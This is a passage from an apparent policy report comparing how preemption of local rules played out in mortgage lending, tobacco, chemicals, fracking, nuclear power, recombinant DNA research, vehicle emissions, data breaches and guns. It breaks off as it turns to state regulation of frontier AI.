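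### Did the exempted loans get worse?

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) studied 1.07 million mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. Nearly all were subprime or one grade above subprime. The researchers counted a loan as defaulting if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments between December 2006 and December 2008, and they adjusted for credit scores, house prices and local unemployment.

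They first compared national banks' loans in states with and without strong lending laws. For fixed-rate refinancing, the odds of default in the states with strong laws were 0.65 times those in other states before the exemption and 0.79 times for loans made in 2005 and 2006, a 20 percent rise in the ratio. Since the housing market in the states with strong laws might have worsened for other reasons, they also compared independent mortgage companies against the same baseline. The independents' ratio barely changed, so the whole 20 percent rise can be attributed to the exemption.

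| Type of loan | Estimated effect on odds of default, loans made in 2004 | Loans made in 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Refinancing, fixed rate | +20% | +20% |
| Refinancing, adjustable rate | +1% | 0% |
| Home purchase, fixed rate | +2% | −10% |
| Home purchase, adjustable rate | −23% | −31% |

Only fixed-rate refinancing, about a sixth of the sample, shows a clear increase in default risk. Ding and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the exemption "consistently increased the default risk" of national banks' loans in states with strong laws. They noted that state laws were usually stricter on refinancing than on home purchases, which would explain why purchase loans show no increase, but not the result for adjustable-rate refinancing. They gave no margin of error for these combined estimates.

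The evidence on loan terms is more consistent. In both kinds of refinancing, the odds that a national bank's loan had at least one risky feature, such as an early-payment penalty or a large final payment, rose by 17 to 27 percent relative to the independents' loans. That comparison does not adjust for differences between borrowers.

The independents may also have been a poor comparison group, because the exemption gave them stronger competitors. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, a draft by Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), compared lenders within the same county and month. National banks became about 14 percent more likely than other lenders to include early-payment penalties, and they began lending to people whose credit scores were 40 points lower on average. Lenders still under state law could not freely copy the penalties, so they competed with risky features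 that the laws did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. They did this only where national banks had a large share of the market. In the more competitive counties, their loans also became 3.5 percent more likely to default.

If that is right, Ding and colleagues understated the harm, especially for adjustable-rate loans. In their figures, the independents' relative odds of default rose by 16 to 44 percent on those loans and by no more than 10 percent on fixed-rate ones. *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar 2019), the published version of the competition study, adds that the independents attracted borrowers by offering low introductory interest rates.

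The timing of an evaluation also matters. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, estimated that the exemption raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006, which raised house prices and local employment. Comparing the counties where national banks were most and least common, they also estimated that the exemption reduced late payments by about 30 percent during the boom, probably because people in trouble could borrow more, and increased them by a similar amount in the recession. A study published in 2006 could therefore have found that removing state law had helped borrowers.

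John Dugan, then head of the OCC, denied that the exemption had caused the crisis. According to *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010), national banks made only 10.6 percent of subprime loans from 2005 to 2007. Of their subprime and near-subprime loans, 22 percent entered foreclosure, compared with 25.7 percent across the market. States had authority over the lenders that made 72 percent of such loans.

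These figures are good evidence that the exemption was not the main cause. The competition study's draft also supports this conclusion, attributing only about a tenth of the growth in predatory loan features to the exemption's direct effect. But Dugan's figures do not show how national banks' loans would have performed under state law. He also understated how far federal preemption reached by 2007. According to Ding and colleagues, in states with strong laws, the share of high-cost loans exempt from state law was 16 percent in 2004 and 46 percent in 2007. Their count includes federal savings institutions, which another agency had exempted in 1996.

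The commission that investigated the financial crisis found that the OCC had ended up "preventing adequate protection for borrowers", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump's New Bank Regulator* (2017). In 2010 Congress required mortgage lenders nationwide to check that borrowers could repay, put bank subsidiaries back under state law, and limited the OCC's power to override state consumer finance laws. To override such a law, the agency must decide case by case, find that the law prevents or significantly interferes with a bank's exercise of its powers, and support that finding with substantial evidence, according to US Code's *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified* (2018).

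The agency can still read those limits loosely. In 2026 it displaced New York's requirement that banks pay interest on money they hold for homeowners' taxes and insurance, along with similar laws in thirteen other states and territories. Opponents objected that the agency lacked substantial evidence. It replied in its *Preemption Determination* (OCC, 2026) that the question was mainly legal and that it had not relied on technical studies or data. It set no federal minimum rate to replace the state ones. One federal appeals court has agreed that such laws are preempted and two have disagreed.

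### Tobacco: weak state laws that blocked strong city ones

Some states had overridden their cities' lending laws, much as the OCC overrode the states' laws. Ding and colleagues found eight state lending laws that added nothing important to federal law, and several of them were passed to override stricter city ordinances. Tobacco companies had for years used weak state laws to override stricter local ones.

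Cities began restricting smoking in restaurants and workplaces well before most states did. Company documents released in lawsuits show that in 1994 Tina Walls, a Philip Morris executive, told colleagues that the company wanted preemption in all fifty states because it was stronger in state legislatures than in local communities. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, explained a year later that an outside lobbyist could not compete in a town hall with local health campaigners, who might live next door to the mayor, but that the campaigners were no match for the lobbyist in a state capital.

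The usual compromise was a modest state law, such as one requiring restaurants to have a nonsmoking section, that also barred cities from going further. The CDC, the federal public health agency, counted 17 states with such provisions on smoking at the end of 1998. From 1999 to 2021, 18 states blocked stricter local rules on workplace smoking, 21 blocked local rules on sales to young people, and 13 blocked local licensing of tobacco shops, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025).

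*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (2012) estimated the effect of preemption by comparing states at the end of 2001. No state had a comprehensive smoking law then, so strong state laws could not explain differences in coverage. States with preemption had fewer local ordinances, and a smaller share of their indoor workers had smoke-free workplaces.

The gap between cities was still there two decades later. *An Association Between State Laws Limiting Local Control and Community Smoke-Free Indoor Air* (Azagba, Ebling and colleagues, 2024) examined complete local smoking bans in workplaces, restaurants, bars or gambling venues. The odds that a city had one were 93 percent lower in states with preemption. If 30 percent of cities in other states had such a ban, about 3 percent would have one in states with preemption.

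Part of this result is nearly automatic, because preemption forbids the ordinances that the researchers counted. Preemption was also common in states where tobacco was popular or economically important, and cities there might have passed few ordinances anyway. But in South Carolina, dozens of cities and counties adopted smoking rules after the state supreme court ruled in 2008 that state law did not block them, which suggests that local demand existed even in such states.

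Preemption may have reduced that demand too. CDC noted that it tends to eliminate the press coverage and public education about secondhand smoke that come with a city council's debate on smoking. CDC's *State and Local Comprehensive Smoke-Free Laws for Worksites, Restaurants, and Bars* reported that about half of Americans lived under comprehensive smoke-free laws by 2015, but no southeastern state had one.

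Rhode Island and Montana used preemption differently. Each passed a strong state law with temporary exemptions for some businesses, and barred stricter local rules only while it phased those exemptions out. Cities regained the power to set stricter rules once the state standard applied in full. By contrast, the expiry of preemption in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act depended only on the passage of time.

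### Chemicals: preemption that waits for federal action

Congress tried to tie preemption to federal progress when it reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The original 1976 law made it so hard for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a chemical that a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban in 1991. States started restricting chemicals themselves, including flame retardants in furniture and bisphenol A in baby bottles. Manufacturers that had been content with a weak federal program became willing to accept a stronger one if it displaced state rules. This change in manufacturers' position fits Hills's theory much better than mortgage lending does.

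Under the 2016 law, the EPA's own steps determine when states lose and regain power over a chemical:

1. The EPA gives the chemical high priority and publishes the scope of its risk evaluation, which lists the uses and hazards it will study. States then cannot adopt new restrictions on those uses.
2. This pause ends when the EPA publishes the evaluation or when its deadline passes, whichever comes first. The deadline is three years after the evaluation begins, with a possible extension of six months.
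3. If the EPA finds no unreasonable risk, its decision displaces state restrictions on the uses it studied.
4. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule. States may act in the meantime, but the federal rule displaces their restrictions once it takes effect.

State restrictions that predate April 22, 2016, still apply, as do state disclosure requirements and state rules identical to the federal ones. A state can also ask the EPA for a waiver.

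The deadline was the most useful part of the design. In December 2019 the EPA began evaluating 20 high-priority chemicals, and by mid-2023 it had finished none. Under a ceiling with no deadline, states would have had to wait until the agency finished. The deadline gave them back the power to act, but only after nearly three years in which they could not adopt new restrictions and the EPA had produced none of its own.

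By the end of 2024, the EPA had issued federal rules for five of the first ten chemicals it reviewed, and one of these rules banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the country. The pause did not apply to those ten chemicals, so New York and Minnesota had already been able to restrict one of them, the solvent trichloroethylene. States could also still regulate chemicals that the EPA had not taken up. Maine and Minnesota passed broad bans on products containing PFAS, a family of chemicals that persist in the environment.

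The arrangement therefore worked reasonably well at preventing an indefinite gap, but poorly at producing fast federal protection. Nobody has measured whether it reduced people's exposure to chemicals. The arrangement also gives the EPA great power, since a finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk displaces state law without replacing it with any restriction. An agency that reached that conclusion too easily could do as much damage as one that ignored the chemical, and states would have no deadline after which they could act.

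### Fracking: Denton's ban

Denton, a city in northern Texas, lost its ban on fracking about six months after voters approved it. Fracking releases oil or gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Denton already had more than 270 gas wells, some of them close to houses. The city had tried to keep new drilling away from homes, but companies argued that its rules did not apply to sites with existing permits. In November 2014, about 59 percent of voters approved the ban. The state's oil and gas association and the Texas General Land Office sued the next day.

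The courts never had to settle the question. In May 2015 Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40, which gave the state exclusive authority over oil and gas operations. Cities could still regulate activity above ground, such as traffic, noise, lighting and the distance between wells and homes, but only if their rules were "commercially reasonable" and did not effectively prohibit drilling. A company resumed fracking in Denton within weeks, and the city council repealed the ban in June.

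Texas had an active oil and gas regulator, the Railroad Commission. Its rules mainly concerned well construction, waste and groundwater, whereas Denton's voters had also objected to noise, fumes and heavy trucks near their homes. House Bill 40 created no new state standard for those problems and let cities address them only as far as drilling companies could reasonably afford.

The state had a plausible argument that Denton's ban imposed costs on people who could not vote on it, since people outside the city owned some of the minerals under it and Texas collected taxes on the gas. But residents bore most of the nuisance, and a legislature that counted every Texan's interests might still have required larger buffers around the wells or paid the people living beside them. The legislature did neither. The ban was in force too briefly for anyone to measure whether it improved health or whether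 ending it did harm.

### Nuclear power: exclusive federal control with two openings

The federal government has almost complete control over the safety of nuclear reactors. It licenses each plant, sets limits on radiation and keeps inspectors on site. Minnesota challenged this control around 1970 by setting far stricter limits on a new plant's radioactive releases than federal rules did. A federal appeals court struck down the state's limits in *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* (1971), and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1972. Federal regulators proposed much stricter limits in 1971. Minnesota's challenge was one of several pressures on them, so its rule may have had some effect even though it was invalid.

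California blocked new nuclear plants on economic rather than safety grounds. A 1976 state law barred new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a workable method for permanently disposing of the most radioactive waste. Pacific Gas and Electric, a power company, argued that this was really a safety rule. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that states could not regulate radiation safety but upheld the law. It accepted California's explanation that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving electricity customers to pay. Congress had left decisions about the need for power plants, and their cost, to the states.

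The law had nearly the same effect as a ban. Four decades later, the United States still had no permanent disposal site, and no company had built a new nuclear plant in California under the law.

The result depended heavily on the purpose the state gave. When Vermont's legislature tried to decide whether the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant could keep running after 2012, legislators talked openly about safety. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that federal law preempted the state's measures. A legislature with good legal advice could have made the same decision while discussing only cost. An exclusive federal law on AI safety might leave states a similar route, such as refusing to let new data centers connect to the grid because of the effect on electricity bills.

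The other opening for state law is a lawsuit after someone is hurt. Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma and was contaminated in 1974. She died in a car crash days later, and her father sued the operator, Kerr-McGee. A jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others. Kerr-McGee argued that the award amounted to state regulation of nuclear safety, and that the company had largely complied with federal rules. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that federal law did not bar punitive damages. The majority admitted that this was in tension with exclusive federal control. But it reasoned that Congress had given no sign of wanting to leave injured people without a remedy, and had passed a law on compensation for nuclear accidents on the assumption that state lawsuits would continue. The family eventually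 settled for $1.38 million.

*Silkwood* preserves part of what Buzbee wanted from a floor. State officials cannot demand a safer plant in advance, but a company that merely meets the federal minimum can still lose in court, so it has a reason to do better. Lawsuits are much less useful against a disaster so large that the company could not pay for the damage.

American commercial reactors have a good safety record. The worst accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, released little radiation, and federal regulators tightened their requirements afterwards. This shows that exclusive federal control can coexist with strict regulation, but it is not evidence that state regulators would have done worse, because states were not allowed to regulate reactor safety.

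### Whether an active standard took the local rule's place

Across the five fields, the best predictor of the result is whether the higher government actively regulated the same risk after displacing the local rule. Active regulation needs specific duties and an agency that enforces them.

| Field | What replaced the local rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Two general federal standards | Riskier loan terms, and more defaults in at least one type of loan |
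| Smoking | Usually a weaker state law | Fewer local bans and fewer protected workers |
| Chemicals | A federal decision on each substance | Slow federal rules, but states could act when the EPA ran late |
| Fracking | Existing state drilling rules | Drilling resumed, with no measurement of its effects |
| Nuclear safety | Federal licensing and inspection | Strict regulation, with one serious accident |

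Uniformity alone did not protect anyone in these cases. National banks had a single set of lending rules after 2004, and restaurants in many states had a single smoking law, but in both fields the people whom local rules had protected ended up with less protection. The loss of local power was much easier to defend where the higher government regulated the risk itself, as with nuclear plants and the smoking laws of Rhode Island and Montana.

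The evidence for this pattern is limited. Only the mortgage and smoking studies compare places or companies with and without preemption, and in both, the replacement was weak. No comparable study shows that a strong replacement produced a good result.

Some cases also don't fit the pattern well. Denton's ban gave way to an established state regulator, but the agency concentrated on other risks, so residents lost the protection they had voted for. The Three Mile Island accident happened under one of the country's most active federal programs. Under chemicals law, a careful federal decision that no restriction is necessary can displace a state restriction. This counts as active regulation but leaves people with no rule. Keeping local law in force did not guarantee safety either. Independent mortgage companies remained under state law throughout the housing boom, and their loans defaulted more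 often than those of banks no longer subject to it.

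## Other fields: what followed when local rules were left in force

Five other fields help explain when a local rule that stays in force protects people: genetic research, smoking, car emissions, data breaches and guns. Genetic research is the closest precedent for a local ban on a risky research capability. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped experiments that Harvard scientists wanted to do, although nobody had been hurt.

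### Cambridge halts some experiments

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into bacteria, which then copy it. Some of the biologists who developed the technique in the early 1970s feared that it could create bacteria that spread disease or resist antibiotics. They voluntarily put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 more than 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to discuss how to continue the work safely.

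The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of recombinant DNA research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, for organisms considered harmless, to P4, which had airlocks and protective clothing. Scientists who ignored them risked losing their federal grants, so the guidelines did not bind companies that took no grants.

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in a crowded part of Cambridge. After a local newspaper reported on it that June, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, called public hearings. On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 precautions, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The left-wing group, which had campaigned against the research, complained that work needing less strict precautions could continue at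 Harvard and MIT. Some later accounts describe the moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA work.

The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, none of whom did genetic research. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. It found unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council passed an ordinance by 9 votes to 0 on February 7, 1977, and the moratorium ended after seven months.

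| | Federal guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with federal funding | Everyone in the city, companies included |
| Most hazardous experiments | Mostly allowed, with P4 precautions | Banned |
| Review | A committee at each institution | The same, with a community member the city approved, plus a city committee to review every proposal |
| Penalty | Loss of federal funding | $200 a day, and possible closure of the laboratory |

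The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added requirements that scientists use only weakened bacteria certified by NIH in P3 experiments, test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether bacteria from the experiments were surviving in laboratory workers' intestines. If NIH later decided that an experiment needed fewer precautions, the looser standard applied in Cambridge only if the city committee approved it. The city later relaxed this arrangement. Under the 1993 text in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), federal changes to what counts as recombinant DNA take effect unless the health commissioner acts within 60 days.

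Cambridge used its moratorium far better than California and Baltimore, which let their facial recognition moratoriums expire without replacing them. The Cambridge council gave a panel a specific question and a few months to answer it, and extended the moratorium until the council could vote on the answer. Harvard and MIT also had a strong reason to cooperate, because they could not start the experiments until the city decided.

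### Why Congress did not override the city

Harvard asked Congress for a federal law, much as Hills would have predicted. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities, according to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*. Harvard argued that scientists should not have to choose a university by its city's rules. In a 1977 letter to Senator Edward Kennedy, the genetics department at Stanford University Medical Center objected that without preemption every town would reopen the debate, leaving researchers unsure what counted as safe.

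Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Members broadly agreed that NIH's safety standards should bind private companies too, but disagreed about whether cities could set stricter ones. One House bill would have let a city keep a stricter rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment, as the congressional staff member Burke Zimmerman explained in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. Kennedy, who sponsored the main Senate bill, wanted to let cities set stricter rules. Harvard withdrew its support from an earlier House bill when an amendment weakened the federal override of local rules, and Senate aides thought Kennedy's bill would fail without such an override.

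Cambridge's moderation made a federal override harder to justify. A White House aide told Chira that the city seemed to have found a workable compromise and that the administration would hate to undo it.

Many scientists also disliked the bills' penalties and lobbied against any statute. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that legislators lost interest during 1977 and 1978 after these appeals. By then experts on infection thought it very unlikely that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could start an epidemic, and NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979. The universities had sought preemption as part of a safety law, so when Congress saw less need for that law, the preemption clause failed too.

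In the 1980s, Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Cambridge, sued over the city's ban on storing highly toxic chemicals, which the firm was studying for the Defense Department. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the ban, finding that federal law did not displace stricter local health rules.

### Did the research leave?

Some DNA research left Cambridge because of the moratorium, but only for a while. In December 1976 the MIT biologist David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, predicted that many leading scientists would leave unless the council lifted the moratorium. The chairman of Harvard's biology department said he knew of nobody who would. McGinn (1976), in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*, found one Harvard researcher whom the moratorium had directly affected, Tom Maniatis, who had taken his work to Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York.

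More scientists moved particular experiments elsewhere than relocated. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes Harvard biologists borrowing space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor and further away until Harvard finished its own P3 laboratory. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared that the city's rules would delay him, so he cloned genes at Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in Britain. Harvard researchers also told Chira they could have made a discovery that a University of California team announced in spring 1977.

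Moving the experiments protected Cambridge from only some of the risk. An accident in New York would not send contaminated waste through the sewers of East Cambridge, but an epidemic that began in New York could still reach Cambridge, and the possibility of an epidemic made the research so frightening. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee had pointed out in 1976 that an escaped organism could threaten the whole world. He meant this as a reason not to single out Cambridge, but it is also a reason to doubt that one city's ban could deal with the worst case.

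Biotechnology companies surprised almost everyone by settling in Cambridge. Biogen considered several cities for its first American laboratory in 1980. In internal papers, it acknowledged that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places, but noted that there "the battle […] has been fought" while the neighboring cities remained uncertain. The Genetics Institute, founded by a Harvard biochemist, faced that uncertainty when it first chose Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting about the laboratory, the city considered a complete ban, and the company gave up. It then opened in Boston, met more opposition there, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

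Biogen wanted settled rules and helped to revive them. When the company first inquired, the city discovered that it had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance in 1978. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but not a full public review of its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. The council passed a revised ordinance in 1981. Banks and landlords later asked for proof of city approval before they would finance a laboratory or lease it space. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules, many based on a model ordinance from the industry's trade association.

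Scheffler argues from this record that local regulation helped anchor the industry. Regulation clearly did not drive the industry out, but it is harder to show that regulation attracted companies, because Biogen's scientists wanted above all to be close to Harvard and MIT. In California, where companies had more suitable locations, Genentech went to South San Francisco partly because it expected demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville for a similar reason.

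Nobody can say that the ordinance prevented an accident. The research turned out to be much safer than its critics feared, in cities with and without local rules, and the National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of it produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. The ordinance did not stop every lapse. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took samples from the sewers. The best evidence in the council's favor is that it gained time to study an uncertain risk while delaying a few laboratories by seven months.

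### Smoking: do city laws help or hinder a state law?

A city that bans smoking in restaurants gets nearly all the benefit itself, because the smoke stays in the restaurant. The main concern is that customers will drive to the next town. Whether the law also helps people elsewhere depends partly on how the state legislature responds.

Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, tested whether city smoking laws make a state law more or less likely. City laws might create a snowball effect that makes a state law more likely. Legislators can see that the policy works and that voters accept it, health groups gain experience, and restaurants under a city ban may want their competitors outside the city to face the same rule. City laws might also act as a pressure valve, making a state law less likely. Support for smoking rules is usually strongest in large cities, and once those cities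 have protected their residents, the people most likely to demand a state law have less need of one.

The study covered state laws from 1975 to 2000 that limited smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. Shipan and Volden estimated how a state's chance of adopting such a law in a given year varied with the extent of local laws inside it. They accounted for what neighboring states and the federal government had done, and for the state's own politics.

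They found both effects, in different states. City laws made a state law more likely where health groups were strong and the legislature was professional, meaning that its members were well paid, had staff and sat for much of the year. Where health groups were weak and legislators had little time or help, city laws tended to relieve the pressure for a state law. That makes sense, because somebody has to study what the cities did and bring it to the legislature.

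The design has limits. Attitudes to smoking were changing everywhere, and a shift in a state's opinion could produce city laws first and a state law later even if neither influenced the other. The study also ended before most states adopted comprehensive smoking bans. Many of the weak state laws barred cities from passing stricter rules, so a new state law was not always a victory for the cities.

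A second study, *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), followed the 675 largest American cities over the same period. Cities learned from earlier adopters, but they also imitated larger cities and worried about losing business to their neighbors. Large cities were better at learning and less afraid of losing business. Small cities relied more on imitation, but the effect of imitation soon faded. The facial recognition bans look much more like imitation than learning, because they spread within months, largely before anyone had results.

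### Car emissions: a large market with federal permission

Federal law generally forbids states to set emission standards for new cars, but it makes an exception for California, which was already regulating smog when Congress imposed the rule in 1967. The EPA must waive preemption for California's standards if they are at least as protective overall as the federal ones. It can refuse only on a few grounds, for example if California does not need its own standards or has given carmakers too little time. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only without changes, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

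Other states' right to copy California's rules gives California influence over cars sold elsewhere. Suppose a cleaner car costs $100 more to make, and building two versions of a model costs the company an extra $80 million a year. If it sells a million cars a year outside California, selling only the cleaner version would cost an extra $100 million, so it builds both. Now suppose states with 300,000 of those sales adopt California's rule. The company has to sell the cleaner car there, and selling it to the remaining 700,000 buyers too would cost an extra $70 million. That is cheaper than building two versions, so the company sells the cleaner car everywhere.

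In practice carmakers have done both. For years they built separate versions for California, but its standards have also repeatedly become the model for national ones. The clearest example is greenhouse gases, which California was the first state to limit for cars. The EPA refused California a waiver in 2008 and granted it in 2009 under a new president. The federal government then wrote national standards that would roughly match California's by 2016, and California agreed to accept any car that met them. Carmakers supported the deal because it gave them a single rule. This is close to Callander and Harstad's staged system, in which a state experiments and the national government later harmonizes. The case is weaker evidence of how much California changed federal standards, because we cannot observe what they would have been otherwise.

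The arrangement's weakness is that California needs federal permission. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to revoke three of the state's waivers. The Act lets a simple majority in each house cancel a recent federal rule and prevents the agency from issuing a similar one without new legislation. The waivers covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035 and two sets of standards for trucks. Congress's audit office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that a waiver was not a "rule" under the Act, but the Senate passed the resolutions anyway. President Trump signed them on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

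The EPA then tried to have Congress cancel four other waivers, for cars, trucks and lawn equipment. On September 2, 2026, Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the attempt. Mindock (2026), in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*, reported that she found California likely to win and accused the EPA of "mind-numbing word calisthenics" in relabeling the waivers as rules. The injunction is temporary and leaves the three revocations of 2025 in place. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, reported that California would lose its power over tailpipe emissions indefinitely if the administration ultimately succeeds. The states that copied California's standards would lose them too, because they have no right to set their own.

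### Data breaches: a notice that is hard to keep in one state

In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had obtained their personal data without permission. It took effect in July 2003 and covered any company that did business in the state and held unencrypted data on its residents. Such a law may reduce harm because people who receive a notice can watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and companies that fear the embarrassment may protect their data better.

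The law had effects far outside California. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, admitted that criminals had opened accounts with it by posing as legitimate businesses. It first notified only about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. Once the breach was public, the company could hardly refuse to tell victims in other states, and after officials there protested, it notified roughly 110,000 more people around the country. Many legislatures passed breach-notification laws within the next two years, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. California had this influence without excluding any product from its market.

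*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the effect of state disclosure laws from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the study compared the change in identity theft after a state acted with the change in states that had not yet acted. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Breaches caused at most 35 percent of the identity theft whose source was known, so the effect on all identity theft would be about 2 percent. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* described an early draft of the paper that also put the reduction at about 2 percent.

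This estimate could understate the laws' effect for two reasons. Companies like ChoicePoint notified people in states without a law, which would have protected some of the comparison group. Notices may also lead people to discover and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. On the other hand, identity theft has many causes that change over time, and one of those could explain a small estimated reduction.

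Later research suggests that it matters who receives the notice. The legal scholar Aniket Kesari compared each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend (abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*). Basic notification laws had almost no effect on reports of identity theft, but laws that also required companies to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10 percent. A regulator can investigate a company's security, which consumers who receive a letter can do little about. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) nevertheless considers it far from settled whether breach laws work at all.

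Congress never replaced the fifty state breach notification laws with a general federal one, although companies complained about the differences between them and members introduced many bills. A company with customers nationwide still has to check dozens of definitions and deadlines after a breach. This burden is real but not prohibitive, since the company can follow the strictest requirements everywhere.

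### Guns: weak laws next door

A state can control who buys guns from its own dealers, but it cannot search every car that crosses its border. Federal law restricts sales to people from other states, so traffickers often have a local resident buy guns in a state with weak laws, or buy them from a private seller there, and then drive the guns to a state where they are harder to get.

Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, measured these flows with records of guns that police recovered in 2009 and the federal firearms bureau traced. The bureau uses a gun's serial number to follow it from the manufacturer to the dealer who first sold it to the public. The dealer's state is the source, and the state where police found the gun is the destination. Using a method from the study of international trade, Knight compared the number of guns that came from the source state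 with the number that came from within the destination state, for each pair of states. For example, if police in a strict state traced 1,000 guns to a neighbor and 4,000 to dealers at home, the ratio would be one to four. He then examined how these ratios varied with distance and with the strictness of each state's laws.

Guns tended to flow from states with weak gun laws to states with strict ones, and the flows were larger between nearby states. More than 1,000 of the guns police recovered in Illinois in 2009 came from Indiana, the largest flow between any two states, according to Brown University (2011). New York's largest outside suppliers were Florida, Georgia and Virginia. Criminals were also more likely to have guns in states whose neighbors had weak laws, so the flows probably did harm in addition to changing where the guns came from.

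*Firearm laws and illegal firearm flow between US states* (2020) later found the same pattern. Other things being equal, each additional 1,000 kilometers between two states reduced gun transfers by 65 percent, and states that shared a border had about two and a half times as many transfers as states that did not. A state 2,000 kilometers away would therefore send about an eighth as many guns as a similar state close by.

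Traces are imperfect evidence of trafficking. Police do not trace every gun, and a trace normally identifies only the first retail sale. In New York, the average gun police traced in 2019 had been sold almost 12 years before they recovered it, according to Vital City's *New York's Iron Pipeline Problem*. Some of those guns must have moved with a lawful owner and been stolen later. States with weak laws may also have more guns to steal or sell, which would make the laws look more important than they are but would not explain why distance and shared borders matter so much.

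The results suggest that strict laws have some effect, because otherwise criminals in strict states would have little reason to get guns from elsewhere. But imports limit what a strict law can do. If 40 percent of a state's crime guns come from outside, a law that shut off every source inside the state would reduce the total by at most 60 percent, and by only 30 percent if imports replaced half of the guns it removed. Knight saw this as an argument for more federal control. The results support a federal floor, which would tighten the laws in the states where the guns come from. A federal ceiling set at the level of the weaker states would remove the strict states' laws without reducing the supply from the weaker ones.

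### What a local rule has to control

A local rule works when the harm, or the people who cause it, must pass through something the local government controls. A city can inspect a laboratory or a restaurant, and neither can operate there without obeying. This control is strongest when the place offers something people can't find elsewhere. Cambridge could be strict with Biogen because no other city had both Harvard and MIT. Berkeley had less leverage over Cetus because Emeryville could offer the company much the same.

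A state that controls access to a large market can influence companies located anywhere, whereas a carmaker might stop selling in a small state that required a special engine. The state may also need federal permission, as California found in 2025. Disclosure rules require less market power, because information published in one state can be read everywhere. But disclosure prevents harm only if someone who receives the information can act on it, which may be why notices to regulators seem to have prevented more harm than letters to consumers.

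Local control fails when the dangerous thing can cross the border easily and unseen. Illinois's gun laws stop at the Indiana border. Austin's facial recognition ban failed in a similar way on a smaller scale, because a detective could email a photo to Leander and get a name back. An AI model can be copied across a border more easily than a gun or a photo can be sent, although its developer still has premises, customers and information that a state can reach. When the product moves freely, a strict state gains little by tightening its own law. It needs a rule that applies at the source, so it must persuade states with weaker laws to act or the federal government to set a minimum for every state.

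## Can state law make frontier AI safer?

A city can ban facial recognition by instructing its own police, but the safety of a frontier model depends on how a private company, often in another state, trains, secures and releases it. A state that wants safer models therefore has to influence the developer, and it has several ways to do so.

### What a state can reach

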